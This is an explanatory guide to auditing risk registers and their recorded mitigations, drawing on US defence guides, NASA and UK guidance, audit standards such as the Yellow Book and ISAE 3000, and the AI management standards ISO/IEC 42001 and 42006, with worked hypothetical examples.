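# Auditing Recorded Risk Mitigations in Defence, Technology and Frontier AI Programmes

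## What a risk register records and how large programmes use it

A risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong with a piece of work, how likely each event is, how much harm it would do, who is responsible for it and what that person is doing about it. Programmes that build missiles, spacecraft or government computer systems routinely keep one. Managers use it to decide where to direct money and attention, while boards, ministries and legislatures use extracts from it to judge whether the programme is under control. Those extracts are useful only if the underlying entries are true, and it is an auditor's job to check whether they are. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same question about their own safeguards. This section starts with defence programmes because they have kept risk registers for decades.

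### The basic terms

The Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023), written for the managers of US weapons programmes, is one of the fullest public accounts of the practice. It defines a risk as a possible future event that would hurt the programme's cost, schedule or performance, with two components, a likelihood and a consequence. An issue is an event that has already happened or is certain to happen, so the team rates it by consequence alone and works on limiting the damage.

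The Department's distinction between risks and issues is inconsistent. It defines an issue as having a likelihood of 5 on a five-point scale, and its glossary limits risks to levels below 5. Yet its scoring table assigns level 5 to events with a probability above 80 and up to 99 per cent, and its sample register has thirteen risks at that level. An auditor who finds a level-5 entry among the risks therefore can't call it misfiled from this text alone, and has to check the programme's own procedure.

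A treatment is the decision whether to mitigate a risk, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. A mitigation is an action or control meant to make the risk less likely or less harmful. Acceptance is a decision to live with the risk as it stands, made by someone with the authority to do so. Documents use these terms differently. The 2023 guide uses "mitigation" for all four options and "control" for acting on the risk itself, while the 2017 edition, excerpted in MITRE's *Risk Management*, used "handle" for the whole step. A register can therefore show a "mitigation strategy" for every risk even if the strategy for half of them is to accept the risk. Using "treatment" for the decision and "mitigation" for the action avoids this confusion.

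Inherent risk is the level of risk before mitigation, and residual risk is the level after it. Registers usually also record a target rating, which is the level the owner expects once all the mitigation work is finished. People often mistake this forecast for the residual risk.

### One entry from opening to closure

In an invented missile programme, the first guided flight is due in October and needs a guidance computer that a subcontractor is building. In January an engineer at the subcontractor sees a circuit board crack on a vibration table. The computer may now not pass its qualification test (the formal trial that shows the hardware can survive flight) in time. She reports a candidate risk, and the programme's guidance lead works out the numbers. On 4 February the risk management board, a senior group that the programme manager chairs, admits the risk to the register. The fields below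 follow the Defense Department's list and sample format, but their contents are invented.

| Field | Entry 47 on 4 February |
|---|---|
| Linked work | Guidance computer, element 1.3.2 of the work breakdown; qualification test in the master schedule |
| Owner | The guidance lead, by name |
| Type and status | Technical; open |
| Risk statement | If the guidance computer does not pass vibration qualification by 30 June, then the first guided flight slips five months and leaves the programme less than two months short of its latest permitted date |
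| Likelihood, consequence | 4, 4 (high) |
| Treatment | Mitigate ("control"), with the reasons for rejecting the alternatives |
| Mitigation | Three dated steps |
| Identified; approved; planned closure | 14 January; 4 February; 15 July |
| Target rating | 1, 4 (low) |
| Plan status | On schedule |

Entry 47's if–then statement gives an event, a date and a loss, so a reviewer can later check whether the risk occurred. "Guidance computer late" would be too vague to check. The entry omits the remedy, as the Department of Defense advises, because a statement that includes one tends to describe the risk as it will be once the remedy has worked.

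The likelihood score of 4 means a probability above 60 and up to 80 per cent. For the consequence, the owner scores cost, schedule and performance separately and uses the highest score. Here the scores are 2, 4 and 1, so the consequence score is 4.

The mitigation is a burn-down plan, which lists dated steps and the rating the risk should have once each is complete.

| Step, with its test of completion | Due | Rating afterwards |
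|---|---|---|
| Redesigned board mount survives full vibration level on the bench with no cracks | 15 March | 3, 4 (moderate) |
| Complete prototype computer runs through the full vibration profile without a reset | 30 April | 2, 4 (moderate) |
| Production-standard computer passes formal qualification and the customer signs the report | 30 June | 1, 4 (low) |

The mount passes on 12 March and the owner lowers the likelihood to 3. On 28 April the prototype resets twice on the table, so the step is incomplete, the likelihood stays at 3, and the plan status changes to late. The board adds a new power connector as a step. It also adds a contingency, triggered if the repeat test fails, to order a previous-generation computer on 1 June. The repeat test succeeds on 27 May and the production computer qualifies on 24 June. On 15 July the board closes the entry and attaches the signed report. The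 entry stays on file because the Department recommends rechecking closed risks periodically in case they have returned.

If 30 June had passed without a successful test, entry 47 would have changed from a risk to an issue. It would no longer have needed a likelihood rating, and the programme would have had to choose between flying with the older computer and flying in March.

### Three questions for an auditor

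An auditor reviewing an entry in a risk register can ask whether the register records a mitigation, whether the team carried it out, and whether it worked. The evidence for each is in a different place, but people confuse the three questions because a single green cell on a status chart seems to cover them all.

The auditor can tell from reading the register whether it records a mitigation. To find out whether the team carried it out, the auditor has to look outside the register for evidence from the work, such as the bench-test log of 12 March, the purchase order for the connector and the revised drawing. It is harder still to tell whether the mitigation worked, because the auditor has to establish what caused any change in the risk. Suppose the new mount stops the cracking but the resets came from the connector all along. The team did everything in the first step on time, but the computer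 is no nearer to passing. Or suppose the test range closes for repairs, which moves the October flight to spring. The risk of delay from the computer falls sharply and the owner lowers the rating, even though the team did nothing to reduce it.

Defence officials have known for some time that a programme can track its risks without acting on them. The 2015 acquisition instruction, as quoted in a talk for project managers at PMINAC (2017), warned that "effective risk management is not just risk identification and tracking". *DoD Risk, Issue, and Opportunity Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (Schlegel, 2015) lists, as a new point of emphasis, tracking whether programmes implement their mitigations rather than tracking the risks. The Department of Defense's current guide goes further and ranks the quality and effect of individual mitigation plans above the process that produces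 them. All of this is advice, however, and the current guide states that it is not a mandatory checklist, so an auditor can hold a programme to it only where the programme has adopted it in its own plan or contract.

### Ratings, treatments and burn-down plans in the Defense Department

The Department's grid turns the two scores into one of three levels. Rows are likelihood and columns are consequence.

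| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | low | moderate | high | high | high |
| 4 | low | moderate | moderate | high | high |
| 3 | low | low | moderate | moderate | high |
| 2 | low | low | low | moderate | moderate |
| 1 | low | low | low | low | moderate |

Each likelihood score covers a band of twenty percentage points. Consequence scores follow written criteria, which for a major programme compare the event with the approved baseline. A cost increase of 10 per cent or more scores 5, at least 5 but under 10 per cent scores 4, and at least 1 but under 5 per cent scores 3. A breach of a key performance parameter, a requirement the system must meet to be worth having, also scores 5. The scores are ordinal, and the Department of Defense warns against fractions such as 2.4, which suggest false precision. Almost every large programme uses a grid of this sort, although such grids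 have critics.

The Department suggests comparing what each mitigation costs with what it might save, since a rating does not settle what to work on first. If an event has probability *p* and would cost *C*, and the mitigation costs *m*, the expected return is *pC − m*. For a 70 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a mitigation that costs $1 million, the return is $6 million. This formula assumes the mitigation removes the risk completely. If it only lowers the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the return is (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*C* − *m*, so a fall from 70 to 30 per cent gives a return of $3 million. An auditor who sees such a return in a register should look for the probability that remains after mitigation.

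Each of the four treatments leaves different records. If the missile programme had accepted the computer risk, it would have had to estimate in advance how much money and time a March flight would take, and then monitor whether the risk became more likely. Avoiding the risk would have meant choosing the older computer from the start. Transferring it might have meant a fixed-price contract that made the subcontractor pay for delay. The Department of Defense points out that such a contract transfers only the financial part of a risk, because the government still needs the product and still gets it late.

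The Department's sample chart for a fictional drone shows how much a one-word treatment can cover. The drone is required to operate at −25°C, but a landing sensor may fail below −20°C. The programme "avoids" this risk by changing the requirement to −20°C and rewriting the operators' manual. A shortage of generator magnets is labelled "transfer" because the programme takes magnets from a lower-priority one. Both decisions may be sensible, but the first removes the risk by requiring less of the drone, while the second presumably adds a risk to the other programme's register.

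For every high and moderate risk, and for selected low ones, the Department expects a burn-down plan whose steps have specific, measurable outcomes. A circuit meeting all its throughput thresholds in a test, with results approved by the user, qualifies as a step, but "performing a test" doesn't. A plan may list meetings, but they don't reduce risk. The steps should also appear in the programme's master schedule with money and staff assigned to them, which gives the auditor a second document to compare with the register. The Department also describes the mistake of listing work that was already in the contract as mitigation without analysing whether that work is enough. Entry 47 would be an example if its only step were the qualification test of 30 June, which the programme had always meant to run.

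The guide follows one high risk through to the end, and it is a good specimen. A drone carries a radar jammer that draws power from a small turbine in the airstream. In early tests the turbine reached only 90 per cent of the power needed, which would cut the jammer's effectiveness by 8 per cent, below a key performance parameter. The rating is 4, 5. The manager compares four options:

- stronger generator magnets, for $1 million, with a 95 per cent chance of success and no delay;
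- a larger air scoop, for $3 million and eight months, with a 70 per cent chance;
- parts that need less power, for $5 million and a year, with a 65 per cent chance;
- a lower requirement, which the user will accept only if nothing else works.

The manager chooses the magnets and schedules tests of magnetic field strength after two months, power on the bench after three and power in flight after five. Each test has a numerical threshold, and failing any of them ends the effort. Passing the first test is meant to reduce the likelihood from 4 to 2, and passing the other two is meant to reduce it to 1.

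The consequence stays at 5 throughout, because better magnets do not reduce the loss if power still falls short. A likelihood of 1 with a consequence of 5 is a moderate risk on the grid, so the entry never reaches "low". The flight test justifies closing it by showing that the event can no longer happen in the form described. Even after that test, the programme keeps checking later test articles and the first production units. An auditor who required a low rating for closure would wrongly mark this one as a failure.

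### Safety hazards under MIL-STD-882E

A computer reset that threatens the schedule when it happens on a vibration table could send a missile into a town if it happens in flight. US defence programmes manage such safety hazards under a separate standard, MIL-STD-882E, which covers hazards to people, equipment and the environment from design through to disposal. The standard binds a contractor when the contract calls for it. If the contract names no specific task, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, according to ANSI's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

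The register's counterpart is the hazard tracking system, which a briefing published by NDIA (2014), the US defence industry's association, puts at the core of the process. It records each hazard, the mishap that could follow, the risk assessments, the mitigation measures and the risk acceptances. It must also record the verification that the risk fell, which answers the third of an auditor's questions. Ordinary programme registers seldom have a field for this.

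The standard rates severity in four categories and probability in six levels, and combines them into a risk rating of High, Serious, Medium or Low. According to another NDIA briefing, the 882E edition dropped the term "residual risk" because policy already specified when someone had to accept a risk, and three other terms take its place. Initial risk is the first assessment and stays fixed as a baseline. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a flight test or the first delivery to troops. Event risk matters most to an auditor because it ties an acceptance to a date and a state of the hardware. The tracking system must have room for several event risks, as NDIA notes, because a missile that was safe enough to fire on an empty range may need a new decision before soldiers handle it.

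The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, since superseded, ranked mitigations in order of preference, starting with design for minimum risk, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. The current edition keeps this order but puts eliminating the hazard first, and AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition, describes the order as one of decreasing effectiveness. For the missile, the best measure is a computer design in which the reset cannot occur. Next comes a separate device that destroys a missile off course, then an alarm for the range safety officer, and last a drill for that officer to follow. The programme also has to estimate and record how much each alternative would reduce the risk. If training is the only recorded mitigation for a hazard, the auditor can ask to see why the team rejected the stronger ones.

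The standard defers to the Department's acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02, on who may accept a risk. Under the 2015 edition, the military department's acquisition executive accepted High risks, the program executive officer (who oversees a portfolio of programmes) accepted Serious ones, and the programme manager accepted the rest. According to AcqNotes, a representative of the eventual users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, and each decision must be documented in the tracking system. If a hazard proves worse in service than expected, the revised risk must be accepted again.

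Entry 47 is an ordinary programme risk, and for these the guide leaves each programme to write down who may close an entry or change a rating. An auditor can check the signature on a hazard against a Department-wide rule, but can check a schedule risk only against the programme's own document.

### NASA's dispositions and the UK's Orange Book

NASA's procedural requirements for risk management, NPR 8000.4, describe a cycle called continuous risk management, in which teams identify, analyse, plan, track and control risks, communicating and documenting throughout. In the planning step, a manager gives every risk a disposition. "Accept" and "mitigate" have their usual meanings. "Watch" means the team takes no action yet but monitors stated indicators, and "research" means the team knows too little to choose and will investigate. "Elevate" passes the decision to the next level of the organisation,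 and "close" ends the entry.

Separate "watch" and "research" categories make it clear when a programme is only monitoring or studying a risk, whereas US defence registers tend to record both under acceptance or control. However, entries can stay in these categories for years. A research entry with no decision deadline is hard to distinguish from neglect, as is a watch entry with no trigger for action. When a risk is elevated to a higher management level, auditors need to check both levels, because the lower one has stopped acting on it and the higher one may never have taken it on.

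The Orange Book is the British government's guidance on risk management, written more for whole departments and their boards than for single programmes. The current version is built around principles for governance and process, which departments must follow or explain why they don't. Many British registers still use the vocabulary of the 2004 edition, in which a department could tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it or terminate the activity that created it. In that vocabulary, "treat" refers only to mitigation, not to every response to a risk.

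That edition also defined residual risk as the exposure left after action, assuming the action is effective. A department that follows this definition to the letter can lower a rating on the day it introduces a control, before anyone knows whether the control works. The Department of Defense, by contrast, wants the plotted position to show the risk if the mitigation fails or never happens. Identical ratings in two registers can therefore mean different things, so an auditor should establish which convention each register uses before comparing ratings.

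### From contractor to department

Contractors and their suppliers are the first to notice most risks in a large programme. They are several levels below the people who answer to a legislature, and someone at each level chooses what to pass on.

Risks are filtered before they enter the register. The engineer with the cracked board has to be willing to report it, and the Department of Defense tells managers not to cultivate a "shoot the messenger" culture. Her candidate risk then goes to a review board, which can approve it, reject it, ask for more information, or hand it to management or engineering to deal with outside the risk process. Handing off small matters makes sense, but it means the register lists only the risks the board admitted, so an audit should also cover the board's minutes and the list of rejected candidates.

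Contractor and government usually keep separate registers, with a joint board for the risks they share. Their interests differ, so a company with a development contract may see no reason to list a risk that will only cause problems in production. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor usually has the authority to decide, and the government's board monitors its progress. Schlegel noted in 2015 that the guidance was "not levied on industry", so the contractor's duty to share risks depends on the contract. The Department recommends common or compatible software (Australia's defence department has a tool called Predict!), but with firewalls around proprietary information, so the government may be unable to read parts of even a shared database.

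Within the programme, only five of the 80 risks in the guide's sample register go on the chart for senior leaders. The register has 14 high, 29 moderate and 37 low risks, so even if all five are high, nine other high risks are left off. Those nine may be well managed at lower levels, which is the purpose of having levels, but a reader of the chart cannot tell. The chart's suggested format includes the risk statement, the consequences, a summary of the main activities, a closure date, and the original, current and predicted positions on the grid. It omits the owner and the reasons for choosing one treatment over another.

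Ratings are also hard to compare across a portfolio, because each programme scores consequence against its own baseline. A 12 per cent overrun on a $200 million programme ($24 million) scores 5, while a 4 per cent overrun on a $10 billion programme ($400 million) scores 3. The Department of Defense acknowledges that absolute sums matter across a portfolio. It also recommends simulating how risks add up, because several moderate risks that occur together can do more damage than the worst single one. A list of the top five risks does not show these combined effects.

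US federal agencies must also maintain a risk profile. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Implementation of the Enterprise Risk Management Process* (2021) describes a register as an inventory of risks and a profile as a prioritised account of the most significant ones. It also sets out the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors. Business units record a description, mitigation plan and progress for each risk, and rate its likelihood and impact as high, medium or low. Risks rated high on both, or important to the whole agency, go to a group of office directors as candidates for the profile. The directors agree a list and plot it on a coloured chart. An executive committee reviews the chart twice a year and makes a recommendation to the chairman, who signs an annual statement on internal control.

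When the inspectors asked for the official profile, nobody produced one. Some staff thought it was the chart, others the committee's slides, and others the discussion at the meeting, which neither responsible office had written down. By that stage, a mitigation plan with steps and dates has been reduced to a coloured mark and a discussion. An auditor can't trace the chairman's statement back to a test report from these, so it is better to start with the lowest-level entries and follow some of them upwards.

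### Which editions are in force

US defence acquisition has been under reform since late 2025, so an auditor has to know which text applied on the day of each decision. A memorandum of 7 November 2025 ordered the changes and created Portfolio Acquisition Executives, as summarised in Carahsoft's *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025). In January 2026 the Air Force presented its part as a move away from what the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center called a "compliance-based process" and towards speed of delivery. The reform includes updates to the 5000-series instructions, on which most of the rules above depend, to cut regulation, according to *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* by the market-research firm GovWin IQ.

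Few of those updates had appeared by the autumn of 2026. The Department of Defense's list of instructions, as of 5 September 2026, includes a second change to the framework instruction, 5000.02, dated 8 April 2026. That instruction now has the prefix DoWI, for Department of War. The instruction on major programmes, 5000.85, has not changed since November 2021, and 5000.88, on engineering, has not changed since it was issued in 2020. A newer instruction, 5010.40 of December 2024, covers enterprise risk management and internal control. As far as can be established, the risk guide is still the September 2023 edition, with small corrections from that December. AcqNotes lists a version of MIL-STD-882E dated 27 September 2023. The services also have their own procedures. A document list at AFACPO, for example, includes version 3.2 of an Air Force process for risk and issue management.

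Some of these texts refer to rules and roles that have since changed. The safety standard still cites instruction 5000.02 for who may accept a risk, but the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), instruction 5000.88, replaced the systems-engineering part of the old 5000.02, so an auditor should look for the authorities there. The guide refers serious programme risks to program executive officers, so where a portfolio acquisition executive is now in charge, there needs to be a written record of who has authority over those risks.

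The meaning of the top consequence score may also depend on when a programme began. A performance score of 5 depends on key performance parameters, which the guide defines using the manual for JCIDS, the Pentagon's requirements process. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Department's acquisition university, records that a new process replaced JCIDS on 15 January 2026. A programme that began before that date will probably keep its old parameters, and one that began after it may have none under that name. In either case, the safest yardstick for an entry is the risk procedure the programme had approved when it made that entry, including the procedure's date and scales.

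## Choosing the audit standard and the level of assurance

An auditor examining a risk register uses two kinds of standard. Auditing standards set out how much evidence to collect, what a finding should contain and how firmly to word the conclusion. Other standards, along with laws, contracts and policies, supply the criterion, the rule the auditor compares the organisation's actions against. For example, a missile programme's approved risk procedure is a criterion. It may require a test result for every completed mitigation, but it doesn't specify how many results the auditor should read before concluding that the programme complied.

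Readers of audit reports easily confuse the auditing standard with the criteria used to judge the register. A statement that an audit followed government auditing standards describes the auditor's method, not the auditor's conclusions about the register. When a company states that it manages risk in line with ISO 31000, it identifies a source of criteria, but the statement doesn't show whether anyone has checked the claim.

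### The Yellow Book on findings and evidence

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, publishes one standard of each kind. Its *Government Auditing Standards*, usually called the Yellow Book, govern the auditor. GAO says the 2024 revision applies to performance audits (audits of how well a programme runs, rather than its accounts) that begin on or after 15 December 2025. *Professional Standards Update No. 101, April Through June 2026* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, 2026) lists no update to the Yellow Book in that quarter.

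A finding under the Yellow Book has up to four elements. The criterion is what should be true, the condition is what the auditor found, the cause is the reason for the gap between them, and the effect is what the gap leads to. Suppose the missile programme's procedure requires a test result for every completed step in a burn-down plan, and 6 of 20 completed steps have none. The auditor finds that the database lets owners mark a step complete without attaching anything. As a result, two risks appear as moderate on the chart for senior leaders although nobody has shown that they fell from high. If the auditor reported only the criterion and the condition, the programme would probably look for the six missing test results and leave the database unchanged.

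Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Appropriate evidence is relevant to the question, valid (it represents what it is said to represent) and reliable. The auditor has enough when the evidence would persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. GAO points out that a large volume of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. A hundred screenshots of a register add little to one, since they all repeat what the owners typed. A single signed test report may be enough to answer the question.

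The Yellow Book also sorts evidence by form, as physical, documentary or testimonial. For entry 47, the cracked circuit board in the guidance computer, the auditor would get physical evidence by watching the repeat vibration test. The test log is documentary evidence, and the guidance lead's account of the test is testimonial. When officials supply the information, the auditor should find out how they made sure it was reliable. For a register, that means asking who checks an owner's entry before the board sees it.

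Owners often tell auditors that they did the work but kept no record. GAO requires the auditor to consider whether a weakness in the programme caused the lack of evidence, and whether it could itself be a finding. If the folder is empty, the auditor can report that the programme can't show the circuit board was tested and that its managers still lowered the rating, but can't conclude that nobody tested it.

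Nothing in these rules obliges a programme to mitigate a risk. The auditor has to bring that obligation from somewhere else.

### Internal auditors and accepted risks

An organisation's internal audit function checks its risk management and reports to the board. The profession's body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), issued the Global Internal Audit Standards in January 2024, effective 9 January 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), following the IIA, defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

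Internal auditors follow a method like the Yellow Book's, comparing a condition with criteria, looking for the root cause and assessing the effect. Standard 11.5 adds a rule on accepted risks, which matters for registers. If the chief audit executive, who heads the internal audit function, concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's stated appetite or tolerance allows, the executive must raise the matter with senior management, and then with the board if senior management doesn't resolve it.

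If the missile programme had accepted the risk that the computer would be late, an auditor checking only compliance with the programme's procedure would look for a signature from someone with the authority to accept that risk. An internal auditor would also have to ask whether a five-month delay is within the limits the board has set. If the board has set none, the internal auditor should tell the board so.

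Standard 15.2 requires internal auditors to confirm that management has carried out the actions it agreed to after an audit. Organisations often track these actions in the same software as their risk mitigations, so a report that "all actions are closed" may cover only last year's audit recommendations and none of the mitigations in the risk register.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, so it can cover a risk register. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised it in 2013 for reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. The standard offers two levels of assurance.

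For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the register records a treatment for every high risk". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong and reports in the negative, stating that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the register is materially wrong. An error is material if it is large enough to affect what readers decide.

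Limited and reasonable assurance also require different fieldwork. If a register lists 120 risks and every owner reports that mitigations are on schedule, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the register's manager, compare this quarter's edition with the last, ask about unexpected changes and trace a few entries to records of the work. If something looked wrong, the auditor would have to investigate it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also examine the controls that keep false entries out of the register and trace many more entries.

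If 12 of the 120 entries are false, an auditor who picks 5 at random and traces each without error has about a 58 per cent chance of finding none of the false ones. If the auditor picks 40, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. ISAE 3000 prescribes neither sample size, and auditors don't rely on random samples alone. Still, an auditor can honestly report that "nothing came to our attention" when one entry in ten is untrue.

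Limited assurance must meaningfully increase readers' confidence, but the level of assurance can range from clearly more than trivial to just short of reasonable. Readers therefore need the auditor's summary of procedures as well as the conclusion. Under US attestation standards, an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. GAO reminds auditors that the report on a review of financial statements must state that the work was substantially less in scope than an audit. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, gives limited assurance on the summary sheets of major defence projects, against guidelines that a parliamentary committee endorses. Some proposals for AI developers use a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels.

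The level of assurance is separate from the question the auditor is answering. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that every risk has a recorded mitigation without giving any assurance that the mitigations worked. In a register of 120 risks, the auditor can quickly check whether the entries are complete by reading them all. Checking that people carried out the mitigations takes site visits and records, and judging whether they worked may take specialists. With a fixed budget, reasonable assurance that owners carried out the mitigations for the 15 worst risks will often be more useful than limited assurance over the whole register. The report then has to state plainly that it leaves out the other 105.

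In an attestation engagement, management makes a statement about the register and the auditor tests it, so a narrow statement produces a narrow audit. In a direct engagement, the auditor assesses the register without needing a statement from management first. Performance audits under GAO's Yellow Book work this way. A direct engagement is safer when the organisation benefits from making a narrow statement.

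### The Green Book on responding to risk

GAO's other standard, the Green Book (*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, 2025), supplies criteria for the organisation. It applies to federal executive agencies under a 1982 law, and state bodies, non-profits and others may adopt it. A defence contractor is bound by it only if the contract or the company's own policy requires it. The 2025 edition replaced the 2014 edition from fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025.

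Under Principle 7, the main text on mitigations, management should identify, analyse and respond to risks. GAO lists four responses: acceptance, avoidance, reduction and sharing. These correspond to the treatments accept, avoid, mitigate and transfer. After designing a response, management considers the residual risk and revises the response if that risk still exceeds the tolerance management has set.

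An auditor who cites the Green Book has to distinguish its requirements from its explanations. Its 17 principles are requirements. The "attributes" under each principle explain it and impose no requirement of their own, except where GAO marks one as a documentation requirement. GAO does not mark the passages on comparing residual risk with tolerance (7.13) and using performance measures to assess a response (7.14), but it does mark paragraph 7.15, which requires management to document the results of its risk assessments, including its response to each risk. Dalkin and colleagues note that this requirement is new in the 2025 edition, so an auditor who applied it to an entry from 2024 would be using a rule that didn't yet exist.

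A documented risk response does not have to be a mitigation. GAO defines acceptance as taking no action and says that accepted risks typically need no controls. A one-line record accepting a risk can therefore satisfy paragraph 7.15 but breach a programme procedure based on the Defense Department's guide, which calls for a cost estimate and continued monitoring.

Other principles cover whether mitigations happen. Principle 12 requires management to implement its control activities, which are the actions it sets up through policies and procedures to reduce risk. For any control, GAO separates three tests:

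- design: whether the control, alone or with others, can address the risk;
- implementation: whether the control exists and the organisation has put it into operation;
- operating effectiveness: whether people applied it at the right times during the period, consistently, as designed, and with the authority and competence to do so.

A control can pass a test of its operation even though its design is inadequate. Suppose a laboratory checks its list of building passes every month to stop former staff from getting in. The guard does the check on the first of each month without fail, so the control operates as designed. But someone who leaves on the second can use their pass for another four weeks. If the laboratory needs to keep people out from the day after they leave, the design is inadequate, and an auditor who tested only the guard's records would miss this.

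The Green Book requires controls to operate effectively, but it applies this requirement to the system as a whole, through its principles and components. A single failed mitigation is a deficiency whose significance management has to assess, but it doesn't automatically make the agency's internal control ineffective.

The March 2026 edition of Circular A-123, issued by the White House budget office (OMB, 2026), sets minimum requirements for evaluation. It says agencies should continue to develop their ability to identify and respond to risks at programme level as well as across the agency. It doesn't prescribe assessments of specific business functions. An auditor still has to consult the programme's own rules to find out which fields its register should contain.

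### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, and its 2018 edition is labelled "guidelines". Its advice on mitigations is good. Clause 6.5 describes a cycle in which an organisation chooses, plans and carries out a treatment, assesses whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treats it further. The plan should give the reasons for the choice, the people accountable, the actions, resources, performance measures and dates. Clause 6.7 covers recording and reporting.

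ISO 31000 uses "should" for all of this. Organisations can't be certified against it, and an auditor can't report a failure to follow it as a breach of a rule. The standard becomes a firm criterion only when someone makes it one, for example in a contract that obliges a supplier to prepare treatment plans with the contents listed in clause 6.5.3. Otherwise, an auditor can use it as a benchmark and describe a missing owner as a departure from recognised guidance.

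ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Its requirements use "shall", and an outside body can certify an organisation against them.

Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation chooses treatments for its AI risks, works out which controls they need, and checks those controls against the reference list in Annex A to make sure it has not missed any. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what was included or excluded. It also writes a risk treatment plan, which sets out how it will treat the risks. Designated management must approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

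Clause 8.3 then requires the organisation to implement the plan and verify its effectiveness. If a treatment does not work, the organisation must review it and update the plan, and it must keep records of the results. Of the standards compared here, this one comes closest to covering all three of an auditor's questions about a mitigation. But it sets no level to which the risk must fall and no deadline for reaching it.

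ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what the audit team must know about AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under the general standard, a certifier first reviews the organisation's documents and readiness, then audits the system in practice. It returns for surveillance audits, usually once a year, and recertifies every three years. Certifiers sample, so they don't test every treatment. A certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope, and it attests to a management system rather than to the safety of a model. An auditor who wants to rely on a certificate should first read its scope and the statement of applicability.

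ISO reviews its standards periodically, so it is worth checking its catalogue for a newer edition before citing a clause.

### What each standard requires of a mitigation

The answers below are for the standards taken alone. "Set by the criterion" means that the auditor has to find the rule elsewhere.

| Standard and edition | Whom it governs | Main text on mitigations | Must the organisation record it? | Carry it out? | Make it work? |
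|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Book, 2024 | Auditors of US government programmes | 8.17–8.18 on criteria; 8.90–8.94 on evidence | Set by the criterion | Set by the criterion | Set by the criterion |
| Global Internal Audit Standards, 2024 | Internal auditors | 13.4 on criteria; 11.5 on accepted risks | Set by the criterion | Set by the criterion | Set by the criterion |
| ISAE 3000 (Revised), 2013 | Assurance practitioners | Paragraph 24 on suitable criteria | Set by the criterion | Set by the criterion | Set by the criterion |
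| Green Book, 2025 | US federal executive agencies | Principle 7, with 7.15; Principle 12 | Yes, including a decision to accept | Yes, for controls | Judged for the control system as a whole |
| ISO 31000:2018 | Anyone who chooses to use it | 6.5 and 6.7 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended to check and treat further |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Organisations that adopt it | 6.1.3 and 8.3 | Yes | Yes | Must verify, and revise what fails |
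| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Certifiers for 42001 | Clause 9 on the audit process | Set by 42001 | Set by 42001 | Set by 42001 |

### One register under different criteria

A hypothetical company supplies the image-recognition software that helps a missile identify its target. Its register lists 12 risks, each with a treatment, an owner and a date. The company chose to mitigate nine of the risks and accept three. The owners of the nine mitigations report that all nine are complete.

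One of the nine involves haze, in which the software sometimes mistakes civil aircraft for targets. As mitigation, the team retrained the software on hazy images, finishing on 3 March, but nobody has since repeated the test that revealed the problem. A second mitigation also has no follow-up test. A software engineer signed the acceptance of one risk, although the company has designated its engineering director to accept AI risks.

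The missile contract requires the supplier to record a treatment, an owner and a date for each risk. All 12 entries in the register meet that criterion. The company also claims conformity with ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor records exceptions under clause 8.3 for two of the nine mitigations, because the company hasn't verified that they worked, and another exception under clause 6.1.3 for the engineer's signature. An auditor using only ISO 31000 would find the same missing tests but could report them only as departures from guidance.

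Suppose the company repeats the haze test on 10 April and the software still mistakes airliners for targets. The company reviews the treatment, adds a sensor to the plan and files the results. This satisfies clause 8.3, so the auditor can clear that exception, although the danger is as great as it was in February. A ministry that wants to know whether the software can tell an airliner from a target needs a different criterion, such as a maximum error rate in haze.

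The choice of criterion can therefore decide the result before any testing begins, and the organisation under audit often has a preference. The auditor should agree on the criterion with whoever will rely on the report and name it in the conclusion. The first result supports the conclusion that "the register met the contract's recording requirements", but not that "the supplier's AI risks are under control".

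### When the only criterion is the organisation's own policy

Many programme risks fall under no outside rule specific enough to test, so the auditor can test only against the organisation's own procedure. GAO's Yellow Book allows this, since its examples of criteria include an organisation's own goals, policies and procedures. The criteria must still be suitable, which means that they are relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and do not omit significant information. ISAE 3000 has a similar list, and presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from recognised experts who followed an open process. That presumption does not cover criteria a company wrote itself, so the auditor has to assess whether they are suitable.

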